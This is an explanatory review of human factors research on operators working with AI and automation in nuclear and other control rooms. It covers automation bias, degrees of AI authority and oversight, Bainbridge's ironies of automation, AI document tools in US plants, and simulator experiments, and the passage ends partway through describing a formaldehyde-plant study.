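# Human factors of people and AI systems working together in control rooms and safety-critical operation

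## The control room, its operators and the AI systems they now work with

Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with machines, and of how to fit equipment, procedures and training to people's abilities and limits. In nuclear plants, chemical plants, power grids and air traffic control, it centres on operators, the specially trained and often licensed people who monitor and control the plant, network or traffic. Operators have worked with automation for decades and are now beginning to work with machine-learning systems, which developers build by fitting a model to data instead of writing out rules. Most of these systems supply information, some recommend actions, and a few act on the process directly.

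Whether an AI system makes a plant safer depends on joint performance, meaning how well the operator and the system perform together. A more accurate model does not guarantee a better result, because the operator may follow its errors or ignore its correct answers.

### What a control-room crew does

A supervisor with a senior licence and two or three reactor operators typically staff the control room of an American pressurised water reactor, a type that keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. A shift manager oversees this crew, and an engineer gives a second opinion on safety when something goes wrong.

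Most of a shift is quiet. Conventional automatic controllers hold pressures, water levels and flows at their targets while the operators scan the displays, log readings, test standby equipment and direct colleagues out in the plant. An alarm sounds when a measured value crosses a set limit. The operator reads it, opens the written response procedure for that alarm, and works through the likely causes, checks and actions. Alarms that arrive one at a time are routine, but after a large fault hundreds may arrive within minutes. Most of these result from a single cause, which the crew has to find among them.

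If conditions go too far outside their normal range, an automatic protection system shuts the reactor down. This system is separate from the equipment that runs the plant day to day and has its own sensors, often four for each important quantity. When two of the four readings cross the shutdown limit, the system releases the control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. The crew then turns to the emergency procedures. The supervisor reads each step aloud, and an operator checks the instrument or moves the control and reports back. If the plant does not respond as described, the procedure gives an alternative.

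Since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear plants have organised their emergency procedures around symptoms, such as falling pressure or lost cooling, so that a crew can protect the core before it knows what has broken. Diagnosis still matters because the crew has to notice when an instrument has failed, or when the plant is in a state that the procedures' writers did not foresee.

The protection system limits the harm that a bad decision in normal running can do, which is a large part of why people consider using AI near a reactor. The crew still has work to do after a shutdown, because nuclear fuel goes on producing heat and people must make sure that cooling continues for days. Other industries have weaker protection. Relays on a power grid quickly disconnect an overloaded line, which protects that line but can overload neighbouring ones, and an air traffic controller cannot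 stop aircraft in mid-air while working out what to do. Findings from one kind of control room therefore may not apply to another.

### Five terms for how operators work

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what will happen next. An operator may see that the level in a water tank is falling, understand that a stuck valve has cut off the supply, and foresee that the pump below will run dry in twenty minutes. An operator who only sees the falling level can read every display correctly and still not expect the pump to run dry.

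Workload is the mental effort a task demands relative to the operator's capacity. A crew running a plant at steady power has capacity to spare. Ten minutes after a shutdown, the same crew is reading procedures, answering telephones and sorting alarms. An AI system that adds another screen to check at that point may take more attention than it saves.

Automation bias has two forms. An operator may follow a machine's output without enough checking, or may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, if a diagnostic display attributes a leak to steam generator A, an operator shows the first form by isolating A without looking at the radiation readings, which point to B. The second form is harder to see afterwards. It occurs when a bearing slowly overheats and nobody checks it because no alert appeared.

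Calibrated trust means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. An operator has calibrated trust in a leak detector if they know that it works well at full power and badly during start-up, and rely on it accordingly. Operators can trust a system too much or too little. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by a British safety consultancy for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes users who learn to trust a system on easy cases and then trust it on hard ones too. It also describes operators who ignore a genuine alarm after many false ones, and users whose confidence may drop when a newly installed system makes errors on tasks that look simple to them.

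Handover is the passing of control between the machine and the operator. When an automatic feedwater controller switches to manual during a shutdown, the operator needs to know immediately the valve's position, which way the water level is moving and what the level should be. Adelard made the general point using the example of a safety driver in an autonomous car. Supervision works only if the driver can recognise that the car is driving unsafely and still has time to stop it.

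### How much authority, and what kind of oversight

Adelard distinguished four degrees of authority. An informative system supplies facts and leaves the operator to interpret them. An advisory system recommends an action and leaves the operator to decide on it and carry it out. A system with limited control takes simple, narrow actions without prior approval, such as moving one actuator within a fixed range. A fully autonomous system plans and carries out complex sequences of actions that affect several connected systems. The last two are both autonomous in the ordinary sense, because a person does not approve each action. British risk tables for AI in nuclear plants build on similar degrees.

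One task shows the differences. A pressurised water reactor is running at steady power, and its average coolant temperature has climbed two degrees above target. A sensor may have drifted, the steam generators may be removing less heat, or plain water may be leaking into the coolant and diluting its boron, which absorbs neutrons, so that the reactor heats up.

| Degree of authority | What the AI system does | What remains for the operator |
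|---|---|---|
| Informative | Plots the readings of all temperature sensors together and retrieves the alarm response and reports of similar events | Finds the cause, chooses an action and carries it out |
| Advisory | Gives boron dilution as the likely cause and recommends closing a water supply valve | Checks the diagnosis, accepts or rejects the advice, closes the valve |
| Limited control | Inserts one group of control rods, up to a fixed limit, until the temperature is back on target | Watches the movement and stops it if it is wrong |
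| Fully autonomous | Plans and carries out a sequence across rods, boron, feedwater and turbine load | Monitors the overall result, with little chance to judge each step |

Operators are less able to check the output of systems further down the table. They can compare a retrieved procedure with the original, but a relevant report that the system left out is much harder to notice than a false one that it included. Checking a recommendation takes more work because the operator has to reconstruct the reasons for it. Adelard observed that the range of possible advice and the grounds for it are much harder to understand than a piece of information.

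A different difficulty with limited control is that it can hide the fault it compensates for. In the temperature example, if the cause is dilution, the inserted rods will bring the temperature back to target while the boron concentration keeps falling. The display that first alerted the operator then looks normal, and the only remaining sign is that the rods sit lower than they should. Conventional rod controllers can mask a dilution in the same way, so plants have alarms on rod position, but an AI controller that can adjust more variables could mask more.

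Adelard considered it unlikely that anyone could list every possible sequence of actions for a fully autonomous system, let alone separate the safe sequences from the unsafe ones. In that case, a monitor could react only after the plant had entered an unsafe state. Adelard expected such systems to stay in uses with no safety significance, or behind external constraints such as a robot's enclosure. It recommended that assurance methods cover levels of autonomy up to limited control before anyone attempts higher levels.

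Adelard listed three forms of oversight, meaning how the person controls what the machine is allowed to do. With a human in command, the AI system acts only on request and performs only the task specified. For example, the operator orders it to lower the temperature by inserting one rod group no more than five steps, and it does that and stops. With a human in the loop, the system may start the process itself, but the operator must approve every rod movement, or at least every important one. With a human on the loop, the system moves the rods without waiting for approval, and the operator supervises and intervenes when necessary. Elsewhere, "human in command" can mean authority over whether and when to use the system at all.

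The two scales overlap but do not match exactly. The same rod controller can run under any of the three forms. An advisory system always has a human in the loop, because nothing happens until the operator acts. A fully autonomous system can hardly have more than a human on the loop, because requiring approval for each step would remove its autonomy. Adelard judged the human in the loop to be the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses, with the human in command for more critical uses or while a new system is on trial. Adelard added that step-by-step approval may not suit fast decisions or large volumes of data.

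According to the same study, organisations often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", who takes the blame for errors they had no practical means of detecting. An approval button shows only that a person was present. Safety depends on whether that person had the time, information and competence to refuse.

### How a learned model differs from conventional automation

A conventional temperature controller follows a rule that an engineer wrote down. It compares the reading with the target and moves the rods in proportion to the difference, within limits that appear in a drawing. Operators learn the rule in training. Complicated conventional automation also surprises its users, but someone can trace the cause in the design documents, whereas a learned model has no equivalent document that explains its behaviour.

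Developers of a learned model state the requirement in general terms ("recognise boron dilution"), assemble examples, and train the model until its outputs fit them, so the examples become the actual specification. Adelard pointed out that if engineers could state the correct output for every input, they could build the function without AI, so the tasks for which people choose a learned model are ones they cannot fully specify. Because the model's behaviour comes from training, removing an error means retraining, which changes the model's behaviour across all inputs and may introduce errors elsewhere. An operator's two years of experience with a model may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave after an update.

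The errors of AI systems also look different from those of conventional equipment. A broken sensor often gives a reading off the scale, and a failed conventional controller tends to freeze or raise a fault signal. A large language model (a system that generates text by continuing the text supplied to it) can give a wrong answer in fluent, plausible prose. Adelard stated that developers cannot in general eliminate this behaviour, so the surrounding system has to catch it. Some errors have no visible symptom. A model may also reach a good result by an unusual route, and an operator who sees only the first steps may mistake them for a failure and intervene to stop a correct action.

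Unfamiliar inputs are another problem for learned models, which do best on conditions that appear often in their training data. Their outputs can also change abruptly between inputs that seem close together, so success on two test cases is weak evidence about a third lying between them. Operating records are overwhelmingly of normal running. Developers can add simulated accidents, but the model then learns the simulator's version of an accident. Adelard expected more unexpected behaviour where other components have failed, because the data represent such conditions poorly. Those are the conditions in which a crew most wants help. Inputs also drift gradually away from the training data as sensors age, so a system that operators had good reason to trust in its first year may become less reliable.

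An operator could presumably use a diagnostic model's confidence scores to decide which diagnoses to act on and which to check, provided the scores match how often the diagnoses are right. If the model gives "boron dilution" a score of 0.93, about 93 of every 100 such diagnoses should prove right in the conditions in which the operator sees them. Developers can test for this match, and adjust the scores, on data they already have, but the match can break down when the plant departs from those data. A model trained to recognise five faults, which must divide its score among them, cannot register a sixth and may give one of the five a high score anyway. Developers derive scores from an extra output trained alongside the diagnosis, from the strength of the output signal, or from how far the answer shifts when the input changes slightly. All of these methods depend on the model whose reliability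 is in doubt. Adelard called such a value "at best an approximation" and advised against using it in any reliability calculation.

The same study concluded that an AI component cannot currently reach the reliability that assessors accept from conventional software, except in the simplest applications. It did not conclude that plants should do without AI. An argument for using AI has to rest on the whole arrangement of model, monitors, procedures and people, including an operator who can recognise an error that looks plausible.

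### Document assistants in American plants

Nearly all the AI that has reached nuclear plants by late 2026 handles documents. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that vendors have offered AI tools to almost all of the 94 American reactors in 2026 and that most have adopted them. Nuclearn, which sells search and paperwork tools, counts more than 65 American partners.

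The most prominent of these products is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant. The Californian company Atomic Canyon developed it with three industry bodies, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported its release to the whole American fleet in August. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), the launch followed a six-month pilot whose early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. NIVA's knowledge assistant uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. Its operating experience assistant searches past event reports by meaning instead of by keyword, and lets users ask follow-up questions about the results.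 The retrieval models behind both were trained on more than 53 million pages of data from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

*IEEE Spectrum*, in the passage that Slashdot reproduced, stated that the NIVA and Nuclearn models "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". NIVA therefore does not move equipment, but it is unclear whether an operator on shift may ask it questions. Neither Axios nor World Nuclear News mentions a rule on this. NIVA can also influence operations indirectly, as when an engineer uses it to find a precedent and writes that precedent into a work instruction, which the crew carries out without knowing where the precedent came from.

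NIVA's answers cite the records behind them. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International says staff can use these citations to verify an answer. It also says earlier work at the Diablo Canyon plant in California proved that the technology could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but it gives no error rate. Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* describes the Diablo Canyon tool as a document search system meant to cut retrieval from hours to seconds, which is useful but does not test judgement. A citation lets a reader confirm that a record exists and what it contains, but not whether the search missed a more relevant one.

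### Advice to operators

A third NIVA assistant would raise the product's degree of automation. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of slides for a Nuclear Regulatory Commission symposium, describes it as an EPRI-led troubleshooting tool that would help draw up plans for degraded components or system conditions. The slides scheduled the module for the second quarter of 2026, but it was still in development at the August launch, with a pilot due later in the year. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it should suggest likely points of failure and take plant staff through a problem step by step.

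That is advice about the state of equipment, and a suggested cause can steer an investigation in a way that a list of documents does not. Its users will mostly be engineers with hours or days to think, unlike a crew in an upset. Researchers are also studying advice for the crew. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes work at Argonne National Laboratory, where engineers combined a diagnostic program called PRO-AID with generative AI so that operators receive the diagnosis as a readable explanation. This division of labour has some appeal because the language model does not have to find the fault, though it can still misdescribe the fault that PRO-AID found.

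### Control of the process

Machine learning has now moved a control rod in a real, though very small, reactor. In July 2026 Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced a joint test with Purdue University and the University of Illinois on PUR-1, Purdue's research reactor in Indiana. The team first adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho through a digital control loop, which makes adjustments automatically and needs no machine learning. It then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to improve a model against a numerical reward. The model ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. Computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a cloud service in Virginia exchanged data in real time. The system calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod to smooth out small fluctuations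 in power, and nobody at the reactor moved a rod by hand. PUR-1's own safety systems remained in full control and could override the commands.

On the scale above, this is limited control, because the controller makes small corrections through one actuator and is backed by an independent protection system. The reactor is also small. Power Magazine's *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets ‘Unprecedented’ NRC License* puts PUR-1 at 12 kilowatts of heat, and it normally runs at one. A large power reactor produces around 3,000 megawatts, about 250,000 times PUR-1's 12 kilowatts. The announcement shows that the remote link and the learned controller worked together on real hardware. It doesn't compare the controller with a human operator or the simpler control loop, or describe how the staff at Purdue supervised the test and when they would have taken over, so it does not yet provide evidence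 about joint performance. The reason for the research is still relevant to operators. Purdue University's *At Indiana’s only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* explains that companies may run many small future reactors from a single distant control centre, which would spread each operator's attention over several reactors.

China's plan is broader and further from use. The Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES), mistakenly described as an AI system in some coverage, is a type of nuclear plant under development at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its core cannot sustain a chain reaction without neutrons from a particle accelerator, so the reaction dies away when the beam stops. The design removes some of the hazards of a conventional reactor but adds an operating problem, because the accelerator, target and core affect one another and the beam has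 to stay stable for long periods.

The AI component is a road map called "AI for ADANES", which the developers presented in Shanghai in July 2026. The Institute of Modern Physics' *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026) describes its five layers: shared data, models of the plant's physics, control of the physical system, coordination of software agents, and continuous evolution. *加速器驱动先进核能系统智能解决方案发布* (2026), from the business news service Yicai, lists four intended uses: fast simulation for designers, intelligent control to keep the beam steady, early warning of faults, and digital assessment of nuclear safety. Only the control function would act on the process. Early warning would inform or advise the operators, while simulation and safety assessment are largely for designers and safety analysts.

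The layer for continuous evolution deserves attention because Adelard regarded systems that keep learning in service as particularly hard to justify, since nobody can yet predict how their behaviour will change. To address the opacity of learned models, the developers combine data with physical models and expert knowledge. Sun and Zheng (2026), in *我国首创人工智能赋能核能技术路线全球首发*, credit this combination with resolving the conflict between black-box AI and an industry that tolerates no safety failures. That claim is premature because the facility where engineers are to verify ADANES is still under construction, and the published outlines do not describe what its operators would do.

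## Why people find it hard to supervise automated systems

Engineers have often designed a plant's automation first and worked out the operators' role afterwards. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants that still shapes most discussion of the subject, explained why that order causes trouble. According to *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017), the accident at Three Mile Island four years before Bainbridge's paper had led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing operators from such systems to eliminate human error. Bainbridge argued that a more advanced control system may depend more on its operator.

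### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who regards operators as unreliable may automate as much as possible. The machine then does the predictable work, and the operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks rarely form a sensible job. The operator has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

Automation also takes away operators' practice at manual control. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly, while beginners make it swing around the target. The judgement of how far and when to move a control weakens without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again. If such an operator takes over and the process starts to swing, they cannot easily tell whether the fault or their own adjustments are the cause. The knowledge needed for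 diagnosis also fades, because people recall what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

People are bad at monitoring. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but someone must then notice when the alarm system fails. Asking operators to keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

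Judging an automated system's decisions is harder still. Plant owners install a computer because it can decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. The operator cannot repeat its calculations in real time and can only consider whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because, if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, the operator has no sound basis for assessing them.

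Operators have to take over from automation when the plant is least normal. They then need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but are likely to have less skill and a heavier workload. They may also not know the plant's current state. Bainbridge observed that manual operators sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act at once after hours of monitoring has no time to prepare this way.

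Training helps only partly. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and written procedures cannot cover every event. Plants train operators to follow instructions, but also rely on them to work out what to do when the instructions are inadequate. The most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, may require the largest investment in operator training.

How strongly the argument applies depends on how much time people have to respond to a failure. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, as they can in a pressurised water reactor, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and failure would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Her argument applies most strongly when people must keep something stable for minutes or hours, such as an aircraft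 in flight, a power grid, or a reactor that needs cooling after shutdown.

### What machine learning changes

Mica Endsley, an American engineer known for her work on situation awareness, revisited the argument forty years later. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023), she found that all the main difficulties carry over to AI, including lost skill, added complexity, higher mental workload at critical moments and weaker situation awareness. The person watching an automated system has the same job however the system's behaviour is produced. Endsley had earlier described the central problem as an "automation conundrum", in which people become less likely to know the critical facts and be able to take over as the automation they oversee becomes more extensive and reliable.

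Learned models change which work is left to the operator. The designers Bainbridge described automated tasks that someone could specify, whereas developers of a learned model automate tasks for which they have data. The operator is therefore left with the rare cases within a task, and the screen may not show when one occurs.

Automated systems are also harder to check when they use learned models. Bainbridge suggested that, if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them using methods and at a speed that operators can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. Engineers could do this with written rules, but with a learned model they have to add an explanation afterwards. Endsley reported that explanation techniques have often served developers better than users. Operators also have no time to study an explanation during a fast-moving event. Endsley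 preferred displays that continuously show what the system detects, what it predicts will happen, what it is about to do and how well it is handling the situation.

People also overestimate how well they understand a situation. Endsley cited a pooled analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46 per cent believed Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 per cent reported greater complacency. Both answers can be accurate, because Autopilot frees drivers to look around at some moments and encourages inattention at others. Operators who do not know that their awareness has dropped have no reason to pay closer attention.

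People who receive advice from an AI system tend to anchor on its recommendation and then look for evidence that confirms it, so their judgement is no longer an independent check. Fluent language can also hide the details people usually use to spot weak information, such as its source, its age and conflicts within the data.

Endsley's claim that AI "is still not that intelligent" is less accurate now, since models can do much of what she said they could not. Greater capability does not weaken the rest of her argument, because her conundrum is that a better system leaves its supervisor less prepared for the failures that remain.

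### Four causes of the out-of-the-loop problem

The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill that makes an operator who has been monitoring an automated system respond slowly or wrongly when they must take over. It has several causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

A lapse of vigilance occurs when an operator who has been watching for a long time misses an event. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, distinguished these lapses from complacency, in which the operator trusts reliable automation too much and detects its failures late or not at all. Alarms help with both if someone foresaw the event and set an alarm for it. The half-hour limit on sustained attention comes from laboratory studies of people watching for rare signals. Control-room operators also test equipment and talk to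 colleagues, so the limit may not apply directly to them.

People who passively monitor a machine can lose awareness of the situation even when they stay attentive. Someone who moves a control expects a certain response and notices if it does not come, while someone who watches a machine move it only has to agree or disagree. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this with a navigation task partly automated by an expert system, a program built on rules taken from specialists. After the expert system failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the lost awareness. Strauch described an earlier experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures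 better than people monitoring an automatic controller. An alarm would not solve this problem, because it alerts the operator to an event without supplying the understanding that comes from having controlled the process.

Poor feedback is a fault in the equipment. A controller that compensates for a developing failure keeps the main readings normal until it can no longer compensate. Control rods in a reactor, for example, can hide a boron dilution this way. Bainbridge wanted automation to monitor its own controls for unusual movements, as well as checking for unusual readings, and to fail obviously. She considered graceful degradation, often listed as a human strength, undesirable in a machine because a slow decline is hard to notice.

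Operators' skills fade over weeks or years without practice, whereas passive processing can affect them within a single session. A short experiment can therefore show that watching impairs awareness, but it can't measure how a decade of watching affects a crew's skills. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, where that was impossible, practise on a simulator.

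The causes can also reinforce one another. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a paper on software agents, summarises the point as "Oversight degrades the overseer". This describes what happens if a person only supervises, but a supervisor who regularly practises the task need not decline.

### Why relying too much can be reasonable

Managers may treat automation bias as carelessness. Much of it would also occur in a careful person with limited time. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) sets this out in a simple model. Let *g* be the reward for a correct decision, *b* the penalty for a wrong one and *c* the effort of working the problem out alone. If the operator would be right with probability *h* and the AI system with probability *a*, the operator does best to accept its advice whenever

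*a* > *h* − *c* / (*g* + *b*).

Suppose the operator would be right 95 per cent of the time and the system 93 per cent, the effort of checking, *c*, is 3 units, and *g* and *b* add up to 100. The threshold is then 92 per cent, which the system exceeds, so the operator accepts its advice despite being the better judge. Higher stakes narrow the gap between the operator's accuracy and the threshold, but the gap disappears only if checking takes no effort. The very high stakes in a nuclear control room favour careful checking, but in an emergency each minute of checking takes time from other urgent work, which raises *c*. An independent protection system may also lower the penalty that an operator expects from a mistake.

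Deferring to an automated system can be sensible even after a full check. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, an operator working alone is wrong once in 50, and their errors are independent, they will disagree about 21 times in 1,000 cases, and the system will be right in 20 of those. An operator who always insisted on their own view would introduce 20 errors for each one corrected. But if the plant enters a state that the training data hardly covered, the system might be wrong in one case out of five and the operator in one out of ten. In 100 such cases, only the operator is right in 18 and only the system is right in 8. The operator should then rely on their own judgement, but their experience with routine cases favours deferring to the system.

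Training has limited power over automation bias because an instructor can warn that the system makes mistakes but can't say when, and every correct output afterwards weakens the warning. Bainbridge pointed out that artificially raising the error rate to keep operators alert would teach them to distrust the system. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments available at the time and found the bias in beginners and experts, and in both individuals and teams. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They also found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention, which suggests that a plant could reduce it by changing operators' workload. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size and persistence of automation bias also appear to vary with the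 task, the interface and who is accountable. Redesigning the work may therefore reduce the bias even if training does not.

Not everyone agrees that reduced checking is reasonable. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best schedule of checks was the same however reliable the automation was, and people with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the model's optimum. Whether it is rational for an operator to check less therefore depends on the losses the analyst assigns to looking and to missing something.

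People can also make worse decisions while behaving reasonably. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) is a theoretical analysis of advice that arrives before a person has gathered their own evidence. In this analysis, the person may gather less evidence, and the effort saved can leave them better off overall even though their decision is worse. In a plant, the operator would save effort, but everyone nearby would share the added risk. One possible remedy is to let operators choose whether and when to see the system's output, so that they can form a diagnosis first, but a crew may not have time for this.

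Operators and AI systems often read the same sensors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who overlooks this and in effect counts the shared evidence twice. Above some level of AI capability, the AI alone outperforms the pair. If the overlap is severe, this happens as soon as the AI is more capable than the person. A person who combined their own judgment with the AI's perfectly would always improve on the AI alone. This supports giving the operator some information the AI lacks, such as a report from a colleague standing next to a pump.

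### How to divide the work

The oldest method of dividing work between people and machines uses a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up in 1951. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly and precisely, doing routine work, calculating and doing many things at once. The designer gives each task to whichever does it better.

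Bainbridge objected that the list ignores how people and machines fit together and how the operator stays capable. Removing the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder, because the easy parts kept the operator practised and informed. AI has also weakened the case for the list. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a review by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) observed that machines now match or exceed people at some tasks once considered uniquely human, and that the list may have no role in future decisions. They also pointed out that a designer can assign a safety function to neither people nor machines. For example, the reaction in some reactors slows as they heat up, and other reactors cool themselves by natural circulation, although a valve that a maintenance worker left closed can stop such a feature from working.

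In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a finer division. They split a task into four stages and let the designer choose a level of automation for each, from fully manual to fully automatic. The table applies the scheme to a leak inside a steam generator.

| Stage | What a highly automated system would do | What the operator might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Select which radiation and water-level readings to show | Sight of a reading that the system left out |
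| Analysing it | Name the leaking generator and estimate the size of the leak | Practice at diagnosis |
| Deciding | Choose when to isolate the generator and how fast to cool the plant | Knowledge of the alternatives and why they are worse |
| Acting | Close the valves and control the cooling | Manual skill and direct feedback |

The designer then examines how each choice affects workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, how reliable the system is, and how serious a wrong action would be. For decisions with serious consequences, the scheme favours less automation in the later stages. Its weakness is that the stages interact. An operator who formally keeps the decision may have little left to decide once the system has selected the evidence and named the cause.

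Kaber and Endsley tested a related scheme with ten levels of automation. Thirty university students had to remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre, and at random moments the computer handed them full manual control for a minute. Students completed the most tasks when the computer only carried out their choices. They completed fewer when they devised the strategy with the computer, possibly because considering its options added to their workload. They missed the most boxes under fully manual control, which suggests that automation also prevents errors. The trials lasted ten minutes and did not involve a plant, so they support the idea of intermediate levels but do not show which level is right for a control room.

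In 2004, Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues argued that dividing a task into parts neglects the work of coordinating those parts. People who work together maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that each can rely on the other to share, and repair it when it breaks down. They also need to predict one another's actions and redirect one another when priorities change. Klein, Woods and colleagues set out ten challenges for building machines that could do the same. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) summarises a later version by Johnson and colleagues, in which people must be able to see what the machine is doing, anticipate what it will do next and redirect it. An automated controller that follows a sensible plan without displaying it fails at least the first of these three requirements, however well its designers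 have allocated the tasks.

### Teammate or tool

Some researchers take the joint-activity view further and treat the AI system as a teammate, which lets them draw on a developed theory of how groups work. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, explain that members of a good team have compatible understandings of the task and of one another's roles. Team members compare what they expected with what happened and correct the differences, so they learn to anticipate what a colleague needs with little discussion. Applying this theory to AI helps researchers notice things that a study of the display alone would miss. Endsley, who supports research on teaming, wrote that operators need to know the state of the plant, the state of the AI system, and how they and the AI system are sharing the work. She also expected a machine teammate to monitor human performance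 and to offer information or help without being asked.

Critics of the idea that people and AI collaborate prefer to treat AI as a tool under human control. Choudhuri and colleagues report that some argue talk of collaboration hides the human labour behind AI systems and gives machines credit that belongs to people. Human-centred designers also dispute that a highly automated system must take authority away from its user, and they aim to combine high automation with strong human control. Lou and colleagues build on team theory but identify a deeper difference, which is that shared norms and institutional responsibility constrain human teammates, whereas an AI agent can revise its plan without these constraints. An operator and an agent might agree about the state of the plant at each moment while the operator gradually loses control of where the plan is heading.

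The word "teammate" may also encourage too much trust. Endsley discourages even "intelligent" and "autonomous" as labels because they raise unrealistic expectations, and "teammate" seems to raise the same concern. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees and found that they disagreed over whether AI should take initiative or be responsible for outcomes. These were office workers, so the survey is weak evidence about licensed operators, but it does show that people don't agree on what "co-worker" means when applied to a machine.

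Much of the dispute over whether an AI system is a tool or a teammate is about vocabulary, since a good tool should also be observable, predictable and directable. The practical disagreement is over initiative and responsibility. A reactor operator should object when a supervisor gives a wrong order, and an AI system that warned a crew against isolating the wrong steam generator would be valuable under either name. However, it could not hold a licence or answer for the result. For control rooms, it is probably better to borrow design requirements from team theory but leave authority and responsibility with identifiable people.

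### What theory leaves to measurement

Together, the theories predict that operators will catch a smaller share of a system's errors as those errors become rarer, and will take over less well after watching the system than after controlling it themselves. If operators see advice before making a diagnosis, their diagnosis should move towards that advice. The theories conflict on other points, such as whether more information about the AI system helps. Endsley expects it to improve awareness, and a NASA lecture similarly presents transparency as a way to reduce the effects of failure. But Bainbridge cited a study in which computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. More information might therefore help crews who have time to read it but hinder those who don't.

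Theory also cannot show whether the gains outweigh the losses. Suppose an advisory system cuts a crew's error rate on familiar faults from 4 to 2 per cent but raises it on unfamiliar ones from 20 to 40 per cent. The crew makes fewer errors overall as long as unfamiliar faults are less than about 9 per cent of all faults. If errors on unfamiliar faults do more damage, the acceptable share is smaller. Simulator experiments can estimate the four error rates but not the share of unfamiliar faults, because the experimenters choose the faults. That share has to come from the records of real plants, which contain so few unfamiliar faults that any estimate will be rough.

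## Experiments with AI advice in simulated plant control rooms

In a simulator, researchers can give the same fault to many people, some with an advisory system and some without, and compare their responses. Operating plants do not allow this comparison because serious faults are rare and no two crews face exactly the same one. One of the fullest experiments with machine-learning advice used a simulated chemical plant. Together, two papers analysing its data suggest that the advice sped up responses to simple faults but had little effect on responses to the hardest one.

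### The formaldehyde plant and its adviser

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) used a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde by reacting methanol with air. Each of the 47 participants dealt with three faults, in runs of 15 to 18 minutes.

The first two faults affected the methanol tank, where nitrogen maintains the pressure. If the pressure falls too far, air can enter the tank and form a flammable mixture. In the first fault, the automatic pressure control failed and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly and, in the meantime, adjust the methanol pump to slow the fall in pressure. The third fault was in the cooling water of a heat exchanger and set off a flood of alarms. Nobody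 could repair this fault from the control room, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague worked on the repair in the plant.

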